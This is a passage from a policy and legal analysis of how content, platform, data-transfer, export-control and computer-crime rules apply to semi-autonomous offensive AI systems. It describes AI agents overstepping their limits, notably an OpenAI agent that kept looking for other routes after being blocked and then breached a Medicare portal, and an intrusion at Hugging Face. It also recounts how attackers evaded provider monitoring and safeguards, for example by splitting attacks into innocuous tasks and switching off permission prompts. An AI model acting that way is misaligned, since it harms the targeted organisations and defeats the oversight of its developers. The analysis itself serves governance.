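# Controls on offensive AI systems keyed to capability, computing power and infrastructure

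## What a semi-autonomous offensive AI system is

An offensive AI system uses artificial intelligence to attack a target, most often a computer network. It is semi-autonomous when it plans and carries out most steps of an attack itself, while people choose the targets or approve key steps. The first publicly documented large-scale campaign of this kind dates from September 2025. A year later, investigators were finding that state spies, extortion gangs and lone activists had similar systems.

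Many existing digital laws cover published content, online platforms or cross-border data. Other rules and proposals cover an AI system's capabilities, the computing power behind it or the commercial services it runs on. How far any of them could restrain a semi-autonomous offensive AI system depends on what the system consists of and who holds each part.

### The parts and who controls them

A semi-autonomous offensive AI system is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and code and can write both. The model consists of an architecture and its weights, which are billions of learned numbers. On its own, a language model only takes in text and returns text. It can act when it runs inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop. In that loop, the model proposes an action, the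 harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Engineers call a model running this way an agent.

| Part | What it does in an attack | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets results, writes code, picks the next step | The provider, if the model stays on the provider's servers (a hosted model); anyone who downloads it, if the developer has published the weights (an open-weight model) |
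| Harness | Splits the job into tasks, keeps records, connects the model to its tools | The attacker, who often starts from free software |
| Tools | Scan networks, test passwords, search databases | No one in particular; many are free security programs |
| Computing power | Runs the model | The provider for a hosted model; the attacker or a cloud company for an open-weight one |
| Servers | Send commands to the victim's network and receive what comes back | Hosting and cloud companies, which rent them out |
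| Human operator | Chooses targets, sets the system up, approves or reviews steps | A government, a criminal group, or nobody else |

A developer uses a very large amount of computing power once, to train the model, and whoever runs the finished model uses a much smaller amount each time. An attacker normally needs computing power only to run the model.

In a case from May 2026, an operator assembled an offensive system from general-purpose parts from several sources, and none of the companies involved supplied such a system. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the campaign to a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai. The operator's main model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through DeepSeek's own online service. The harness was a free program called Hermes Agent, and much of the attack code was already public. The operator gave orders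 through the messaging app Telegram.

The third column of the table is also incomplete, because attackers steal access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of cases the AI developer disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model. The real customer pays for the computing power, and the provider's records point to the wrong person.

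### How an intrusion unfolds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is code, or a series of inputs, that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Google counted 22 zero-days under attack in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). That count does not measure AI's contribution, since attackers were using zero-days long before they had AI.

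Known flaws are dangerous too. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that when a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can study it to learn what was wrong, and users who have not installed it stay exposed. AI shortens the time between the fix and the first attack.

An intrusion usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker maps the target's systems and looks for a way in. The attacker then gains initial access through an exploit, a stolen password or a deceived employee, gathers more credentials (passwords and digital keys), and uses them to reach other machines (lateral movement). Many attackers also leave themselves a hidden way back in. At the end, they copy data out (exfiltration) or encrypt it and demand a ransom.

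Exploits are therefore only one part of an attack. Most of the intrusions that Anthropic traced to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, began with compromised credentials. The company argued that commentators worry too much about AI writing exploits and too little about AI speeding up every other stage of an attack. If that is right, a legal definition of offensive capability that mentioned only exploits would leave out much of what AI contributes to attacks.

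Defenders go through the same stages. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report what they find, so most of the tools and skills are dual-use, serving defence as well as attack. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that simulates attacks for AI developers, says that traffic from the best-known AI campaign looked to the model's provider like someone doing security work on their own systems. The owner's consent separates a test from a crime, but a single request to a model doesn't reliably show whether the owner has consented.

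### Degrees of autonomy

In an assisted attack, a person does the work and consults the model along the way. Irregular gives typical examples, such as an operator pasting in an error log, asking for ideas or getting help with a script. The help can be substantial. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. As far as Google described it, the model helped make one component of a larger attack that people were planning.

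The reference case for the semi-autonomous degree is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside their own harness, which split the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to several copies of the model.

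Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets. They then stepped in to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorise the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and decide what data to take and keep. These interventions were brief. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the extraction of a database, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

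Anthropic inferred the percentage from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests. It could see only the use of its own model, so the estimate excludes anything the group did by other means. The percentage also measures the share of effort, not the importance of each decision. Humans still chose whom to attack, whether to break in and what to steal, which are the decisions a court would care about most. They also had to check the model's work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that did not work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

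That obstacle has since shrunk. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of operating had spread to every class of actor it investigated, though people still set targets and reviewed what the system took. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had seen, so they are good evidence of what attackers can do but not of how often they do it.

In a fully autonomous attack, no person approves any step once the system is running. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Its central example, as Otto recounts it, is a system Google named exploit_agent, apparently built by Russian speakers. The system watches for newly published fixes to widely used software, works out what flaw each one repairs, writes an exploit and runs it. Google's analysts believe this is the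 first attack that AI has run from end to end. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

Other claims of full autonomy are less clear-cut. The security company Sysdig described an extortion operation it called JadePuffer as "driven end-to-end by a large language model" (quoted in Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*). But according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, the operation still needed a human in the loop. Whether an operation counts as fully autonomous depends largely on whether setup is included, because somebody has to build the harness, find servers and start the system, even if nobody intervenes afterwards.

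In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that this happened during security testing by OpenAI. Hugging Face found that an autonomous agent system had driven the whole intrusion. Apparently, no hostile operator had picked the victim.

Autonomy depends partly on how someone runs a system, so it can change without any change to the model. The operator in Zhuhai altered the settings of several coding agents so that they no longer asked permission before acting. Unit 42 found that the autonomous attempts all failed, but that the same operator, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The autonomous failures were narrow, though, because the targets happened to have settings that blocked the attack.

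### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

Policy researchers have set a more demanding standard, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). Under their 2026 definition, a HACCA can start and sustain an entire cyber operation without human supervision, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or above. That level is the third step on a five-step scale by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and its operations are equivalent to what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million.

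The definition requires a HACCA to be able to get through well-defended networks in many stages and keep its access for weeks or longer while avoiding detection. The system must also be able to sustain itself by setting up its own servers, obtaining money and computing power, coordinating copies of itself and evading attempts to shut it down. The researchers extended past trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete and arrived at 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for the first such systems, though they called the extrapolation naive.

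No publicly reported operation meets the whole definition, but several of its elements have appeared separately. exploit_agent ran unattended, though Otto notes that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces. The 2025 espionage campaign reached major companies and government agencies, but people approved the key steps and the provider could close the accounts it used. In later cases from Anthropic, a Russian espionage group's agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group's search for new vulnerabilities continued while its operators were away. A third group's operation automatically switched to its victims' API keys once it had stolen them, which is a crude way of acquiring computing power.

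No single system does all of this for months against a well-defended target. Costello told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an edge in long, targeted operations. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because investigators can only report the attacks they catch, and quiet attacks are harder to catch. Official capability tests avoid this particular bias because they measure models under controlled conditions.

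### Physical weapons

The term "offensive system" also covers physical weapons with autonomous functions, such as a drone that finds and strikes a target after launch without further orders. Diplomats have mostly discussed autonomous weapons and the behaviour of states in cyberspace in separate United Nations processes. In the weapons talks, states agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

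Some attacks fall into both categories. Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted Iranian nuclear facilities, could recognise by itself the specific type of industrial controller that its makers wanted to sabotage. But it was a fixed program with one job, whereas an agent built on a language model can change its plan when something fails. For a regulator, the more important difference is that a drone is a physical object that someone must manufacture and ship, and that a customs officer can stop on the way, while a harness is a set of files.

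### What a rule can attach to

Every legal rule has a trigger, a fact that makes it apply. The table lists eight possible triggers and, for each, the facts of the 2025 espionage campaign that would be relevant to a rule of that type.

| Trigger | What brings the rule into play | What it would find in the 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Material that someone publishes or shares | Very little: spies keep what they steal |
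| Platform | A service that carries other people's posts or sales | Again little |
| Data transfer | Information, often personal data, crossing a border | Stolen files, if they left the country |
| Item | A listed good, program or technology | The harness and tools, if a list covered them |
| Capability | What a system can do | The model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws |
| Computing power | The amount or type that someone uses, sells or rents | The chips that trained and ran the model |
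| Infrastructure | A service that the operation depends on | The attackers' accounts with Anthropic |
| Conduct | What a person does | Breaking in and stealing data |

Some of these categories overlap. Export controls require a government licence before a listed item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. They belong under "item", but the lists often describe items by what they do, which makes them similar to capability controls. A data centre can fall under both compute and infrastructure controls. Compute controls are based on the number of chips or the number of arithmetic operations they perform, while infrastructure controls are based on who rents the chips and for what purpose. Platform rules and infrastructure rules both put duties on companies, but platform rules cover what users post or sell, while infrastructure rules cover who customers are and what they do, even if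 they publish nothing.

Conduct is the most direct trigger, since breaking into someone else's network is a crime in most countries whatever tools the intruder uses. But to enforce such a law, a government must identify and catch the intruders, which is hard when they work for another state. In the 2025 campaign, a private company, Anthropic, was the first to intervene, and it did so at the level of infrastructure. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the attackers' accounts as it found them.

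## How far rules on content, platforms and data transfers reach

Anthropic could shut out the spies in the 2025 campaign because they were using accounts on its service. Much of the digital law of the past decade gives duties to companies in a similar position, which store, spread or send other people's information. Legislators wrote those laws mainly for other harms, such as illegal posts, unsafe goods and personal data going to countries that protect it poorly. But the laws are in force and regulators know how to use them, so what any new control would need to add depends partly on how much of an AI-run attack these laws already cover.

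### Objects, duty-holders and triggers

| Kind of rule | Object | Who has the duty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Unlawful or forbidden material | A company that stores the material for users or generates it for them | Usually, the company learns of the material |
| Platform | A service that spreads users' material to the public or lets them trade | The company that runs the service | Running such a service; the heaviest duties start at a set number of users |
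| Data transfer | Personal or otherwise sensitive data | The organisation that holds the data | Sending the data abroad, or giving someone abroad access |

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), fully in force since February 2024, regulates both content and platforms. It defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through its connection to an activity. That is broad enough to include a stolen password list or working ransomware. A hosting company is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it loses that protection if it does not act quickly once it knows. It must also give the public a way to report such material. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store.

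China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They ban categories of output, such as incitement to subversion, and make the provider responsible for what its model generates. A provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must also restrict or cut off that customer, keep the records and report to the authorities. The Measures do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

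The DSA's platform duties apply to hosting services that spread material to the public at their users' request. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services create systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal content or distorting elections. They must then reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Private messages do not count as spreading material to the public, so the platform duties would not cover the orders that the operator in Zhuhai sent to an agent over Telegram, even inside the EU.

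Data-transfer rules vary more between countries. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the destination protects the data adequately, a contract or similar safeguard provides the missing protection, or a narrow exception applies. The US Department of Justice's bulk sensitive data rule, in force since April 2025, is a national security measure. It bans or restricts certain commercial deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to large sets of Americans' data. The threshold is more than 10,000 people for health records and more than 100 for human genomes. In China, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", or personal information on more than a million people in a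 year. Lower thresholds apply to sensitive information and to operators of critical infrastructure.

### The misfit argument

The case that these rules fit AI-run attacks badly has four premises:

1. Such a rule works only if an identifiable party can see the regulated object and stop it.
2. An attack is a sequence of commands to machines, many of them harmless alone.
3. An attack may run on no platform.
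4. The harm may need no data to leave.

If all four are true, regulators could enforce every content, platform and transfer rule perfectly and an attack could still succeed.

A moderator can often recognize an illegal post from its content alone, but commands are harder to judge this way. Administrators list the files on a server, try passwords and open connections to other machines every day. As with penetration tests, only the owner's consent separates their commands from an intruder's.

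Reddie (2026), a researcher on technology and security at the University of California, Berkeley, raises a more general version of the problem in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Reddie asks whether US export controls, which were built to control things, can govern capabilities. Content and data are things in this sense, because a company can find them, delete them or decline to send them. The ability to break into a network is harder to control that way because it appears only when somebody uses it.

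### An attack on a hospital

Suppose an operator in state A downloads an open-weight model, rents servers in state B, and installs the model there with a purpose-built harness. The operator chooses a hospital in state C as the target. The system logs in with a stolen password, reaches the machines that hold patient records, encrypts them once the operator approves, and leaves a ransom demand.

To give the existing rules their best chance, let B and C be members of the EU, and A a country outside it.

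| Step | Who could notice | What the content, platform and transfer laws require |
|---|---|---|
| The operator downloads the model | The website that hosts it | Nothing, since the file is lawful and so is downloading it |
| The operator rents servers and installs the system | The hosting company, if it looked | Nothing until somebody notifies the company or it finds out by itself |
| The system logs in and moves through the network | The hospital, if its monitoring is good | The hospital should already have had adequate security under the GDPR |
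| The system encrypts the records | The hospital | Nothing that would stop the encryption |
| The hospital investigates | The hospital, then police and the hosting company | The hospital reports the breach; the hosting company acts on a notice |

The content rules apply most directly to the hosting company in B. If the hospital's investigators trace the connection to a particular server, they can send the company a notice under the DSA, and it must then act or risk liability. It must also promptly inform the police if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, such as an attack on a hospital. Both duties depend on what the company knows, but the customer may have encrypted the rented disks, and no law requires the company to search them.

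Timing is the larger difficulty. A system working at the pace of the 2025 campaign could go from the first login to encrypting records in a night, but someone at the hospital has to detect the attack and find its source before sending the notice to a company in another country. The notice might still protect the next victim of the same server.

Platform rules add no controls in this case, because the operator published no posts, sold nothing on a marketplace and gathered no audience. A website that offers the model for download may well be a platform, but a general-purpose model is not illegal content. The model's developer may have separate duties under the EU's AI Act if the model is among the most capable.

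The operator also did not need to move any data across a border, because encrypting the records where they were was enough to stop the hospital from working. The GDPR still applies through its rules on security breaches. Its definition of a personal data breach includes the loss of data as well as their disclosure, and European data protection authorities give a hospital that cannot reach its patients' records as an example. The resulting duties all fall on the hospital, as the victim. It must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and the regulator can fine it if its security was poor.

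European guidance treats a transfer as something an organisation does, when it sends data to a recipient abroad or makes them available there. The transfer rules therefore don't cover data that an attacker steals, though someone defending the current rules could point out that many attackers do take data and that the law already covers stolen data. Suppose the system copies the patient records to B before encrypting them, and the operator downloads them in A. Personal data have left the EU without any safeguard, but the hospital neither sent them abroad nor made them available there. If the hospital failed, it failed to protect the data well enough, which is a matter for the security rules.

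Moving the hospital does not help much. If C is the United States and A is one of the six listed countries, the Justice Department's rule covers sales of data and supplier, employment and investment agreements, but not theft. If C is China, the required security assessment is for organisations that want to export data, and the hospital did not want to export any. The US rule could help before the attack, though, because it stops American data brokers from knowingly selling large sets of location or financial records to buyers in the six countries. An attacker who can buy such records on hospital staff can more easily choose whom to deceive or blackmail. The rule therefore makes preparation harder for a foreign intelligence service, but it would not stop a gang that finds passwords in an old leak.

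### Refusals and account monitoring

A better objection to the misfit argument is that companies that provide models already use tools that resemble content and platform rules, and those tools stop some attacks. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests to write malware, which is much like building a content rule into the model. Providers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns of use and suspend customers, as a platform does when it moderates its users.

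Test results from China give some idea of how well refusals prevent misuse. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published an evaluation of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have caused harm without editing. The models resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, but refused less than 40 per cent of more advanced prompts designed to get around the safeguards.

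The models refused often, and a curious amateur might have given up, but a harness can keep retrying automatically. If every attempt were independent, a program that rephrased the same rewriting request five times would have less than a one in twenty chance of being refused all five times. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused once tends to refuse similar requests, but retrying takes an attacker very little effort. The tests are also a year old and measured single pieces of code, so they are weak evidence of how current models would respond to a whole operation.

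The same think tank noted that Chinese evaluations focus more on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign ones focus more on malicious use and the most severe risks. This difference could affect what regulators find, because a model could pass a strict test of political content and still help with an intrusion.

Account monitoring worked better than refusals in the 2025 campaign, which Anthropic detected even though the model had carried out the disguised tasks. If the hospital's attacker had used a hosted model, the provider could have seen the commands as they came in. China's Interim Measures would have required a provider within their scope to cut off the customer and report the case once it discovered what the customer was doing. That rule fits the operator in Zhuhai, who used DeepSeek's own online service, better than the attacker in the hospital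 example.

The objection therefore holds for hosted models but not in the hospital case, where the operator has no account to suspend and can alter a downloaded model to refuse less. Reddie observes that rules on the use of AI make companies the gatekeepers, because the rules depend on providers to monitor customers and judge their intentions, even though the companies' commercial interests may differ from the public's.

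### Computer-crime law

The hospital's attacker has clearly committed a crime. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with more than 70 parties, requires its members to punish intentional access to a computer system without right, as well as interference with data and systems. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who knowingly sends "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer. Both make the offence depend on permission and intent, so the law has covered harmless-looking commands for decades.

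Criminal law can also apply before an attack begins. The Budapest Convention covers making, selling or obtaining a program designed or adapted primarily for committing these offences, if the person intends it to be used that way. It exempts authorised testing. A harness written to break into hospitals and extort them would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model or the free tools of penetration testers would not. If one person builds the harness and another uses it, a prosecutor has to prove what each of them intended.

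New rules about models, chips or cloud accounts may be useful even where the law already forbids an attack, because that law can be hard to enforce. In the hospital case, police in C trace the attack to a server in B and ask the hosting company who rented it. The name may be false, or may belong to a customer whose account the attacker had stolen, as with the API keys in one of Anthropic's cases. Even if investigators identify the operator, that person is in A, whose government may refuse to hand over its citizens or may have ordered the attack, so the threat of prison may not deter an operator who doesn't expect to be arrested.

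The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly treats criminal law as one instrument among several. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists five approaches that may all be necessary: criminalising the misuse of models, targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights and international cooperation. The committee warned that each has limitations if pursued alone. It also pointed out that companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the advanced models. That weakens the duty on developers as much as it weakens the criminal law, at least for a country in Britain's position.

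A semi-autonomous attack still involves a person with criminal intent. The operator chose the hospital and approved the encryption, and records of those decisions would be strong evidence in court. Criminal law is harder to apply when nobody decided to attack.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study public spending on medicines. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his *Press conference* (2026) that the agent was repeatedly blocked, looked for other ways to get the information, and gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files.

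Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents that a minister later gave to parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. At the Medicare portal, it found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

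Rules on content, platforms and data transfers would not have covered this. Content rules would not have applied because the agent published nothing. Platform rules would not have applied because the portal is a government website that carries no users' posts, and the agent was running inside OpenAI. Some of the files went to a company abroad, but the rules on transfers cover only personal data, which the files did not contain, and Australia did not intend to send them. Without personal data in the files, the duty to report a breach under privacy law would not have applied either.

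Computer-crime law, which on paper suited the hospital case well, is also hard to apply here. Australia's Criminal Code punishes a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if that person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The researchers wanted a study of public spending. The agent continued after the server had blocked it, but an agent is not a person in law. Prosecutors might use the Code's provisions on companies, under which a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence can substitute for intent, but a careless test falls short of that. Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Legal responsibility for such events is a wider question, which Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, describes as emerging as AI becomes more autonomous.

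This should have been an easy case for a regulator, because one company had developed the model, was running the agent and kept the records. It could have seen every command and stopped the agent at any point. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the Australian agency 29 days later, on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. Staff there found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the head of research at Manifold Security, who concluded that organisations running agents should assume they cannot see such behaviour either unless they monitor the agents as they work.

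A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline like the GDPR's, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard about the breach nearly four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach gives it no reason to become aware sooner. A law would have to require monitoring to shorten that period.

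OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the July intrusion at Hugging Face to models solving hard tasks with misaligned strategies, meaning methods their developers did not intend. The company considers the intrusion the most severe of the such cases it has identified. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports.

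Australia's government has been moving towards compulsory rules. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for identifying this kind of AI-driven incident. It noted that AI developers have the best view of how their models behave, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but the review itself creates no duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

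Legislation planned for 2027 would go further, with a dedicated regulator that could impose large penalties. The government is also considering a new crime, which *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, in Dynamic Business, describes as a company's failure to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its models. This offence would avoid the problem of intent, because a court would examine the company's precautions and would not need to find that anyone wanted the break-in. It would suit the Medicare case very well but looks much less promising for the hospital case, because the developer lost control of the model when the operator downloaded it, and a court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable before then.

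### Which premises hold

Data transfer rules are said to be a poor fit for offensive AI because the harm may not require any data to leave. That premise is sound, but the argument could have gone further. Even when data do leave, the rules apply to the organisation that lost them, not to the thief.

An attack may also use no platform as the DSA defines the term, but a company is usually still involved. The hospital's attacker, for example, rented servers. Attackers can avoid hosting companies by using their own machines or hijacked ones, but this takes more effort and is less reliable.

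Many commands look harmless to anyone who sees only one of them, but not to a party that sees the whole sequence, which could be the provider of a hosted model or a victim with good monitoring. This makes detection harder, but the law can still cover individual commands, and computer-crime statutes already do.

A rule needs an identifiable party who can see the regulated object and stop it only when the purpose is to interrupt an attack. Fines can push hospitals to improve their security, and courts can punish an intruder years later, even if no one could watch the attack. A party with that ability may also fail to notice an attack, as in the Medicare breach, where one that could have seen and stopped everything did not notice for weeks. In the hospital case, the only outsider who could interrupt the attack is the hosting company in B, and European law lets it wait for a notice.

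## Whether remote use of a model counts as an export

In the hospital case, most of the legal duties begin only after somebody has noticed the attack. Export controls apply earlier. An exporter needs a licence before exporting a listed item, so a government can keep the item from a likely attacker without first detecting an attack. In the United States, the main rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover software and technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

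Under the EAR, an export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. An engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from abroad may need a licence first. In each case, someone acquires an object, a file or knowledge.

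When a customer uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The spies in the 2025 campaign used Anthropic's model without holding a copy of it. In such cases, Reddie says, access to a capability crosses the border, but possession of the technology does not. Reddie therefore doubts the use of controls on items to govern capabilities. A licensing officer can ask where an item is going, but people in many countries can use a hosted model that stays where it is.

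BIS had long held that this kind of remote use was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing. BIS took the same view of software on American servers, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026, when its parent department took a different position.

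### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report.

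On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that, until further notice, it would need a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export" of the two models. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those Anthropic employed in the United States.

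The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that it was complying but disagreed. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

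Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could again use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department did so after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic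 promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the model and its safeguards before release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work with the government, and Anthropic described the rest as new proposals.

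### The legal grounds

BIS normally controls an item by adding it to a public list, usually after inviting comments on a draft rule. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The Anthropic letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two legal provisions.

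The first is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that the two models posed such a risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but Anthropic said his letter gave no specific details of the concern.

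The provision names particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreign national, including those of allied countries. The law firm Mayer Brown could find no precedent for this (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Providers often don't know who is behind an account, so the government could argue that a narrower order would let a spy pose as a customer from a friendly country. But the order didn't fully solve that problem either, because it left Americans free to use the models, and a spy could equally pose as an American or steal an American's API key.

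The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process in the same section (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That defends the procedure used for the letter, but it does not obviously answer the question about the statute, which has its own steps for identifying an emerging technology.

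Even if both grounds hold, the letter required a licence only for exports, re-exports, transfers and their deemed equivalents. If a foreigner's use of a hosted model doesn't count as any of these, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers without a licence.

### Access and release

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that Commerce probably lacked this authority. For foreigners inside the United States, it argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that neither is "potential access" to technology, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. On this reading, BIS has nothing to license, except perhaps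 for foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights.

For customers abroad, the government would have to show that Anthropic sent or took the model out of the country. The weights did not move, and BIS's advisory opinions weigh against treating remote access as an export. BIS can change its position, since the opinions are not statutes, but a court would probably want to know why it had done so in a private letter to one company.

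Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control.

| Possible controlled item | Whose access would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and any foreigner who receives a copy | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Use of the running model | Every foreign customer | BIS had long said that remote use of software is not an export |
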